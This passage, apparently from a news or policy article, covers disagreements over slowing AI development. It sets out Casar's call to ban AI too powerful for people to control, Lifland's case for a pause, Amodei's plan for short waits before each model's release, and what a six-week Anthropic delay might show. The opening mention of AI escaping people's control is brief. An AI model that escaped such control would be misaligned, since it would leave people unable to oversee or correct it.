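Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. US Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes people can build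 it safely.

Evidence from the delays could change some of these views. The case for slowing down would be weaker if Anthropic ended its six weeks with as many unanswered questions about alignment as it started with, or if a less careful developer used the time to overtake it. The case would be stronger if reviewers found serious errors they would otherwise have missed. Outsiders would know which had happened only if Anthropic published what its staff checked and what they found.

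Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much time people need. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and his plan starts with a wait of two or three months for each new model. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, even if AI speeds up safety research. The United States does not lead China by many years, so he concludes that a slowdown long enough to work would probably require China's agreement.
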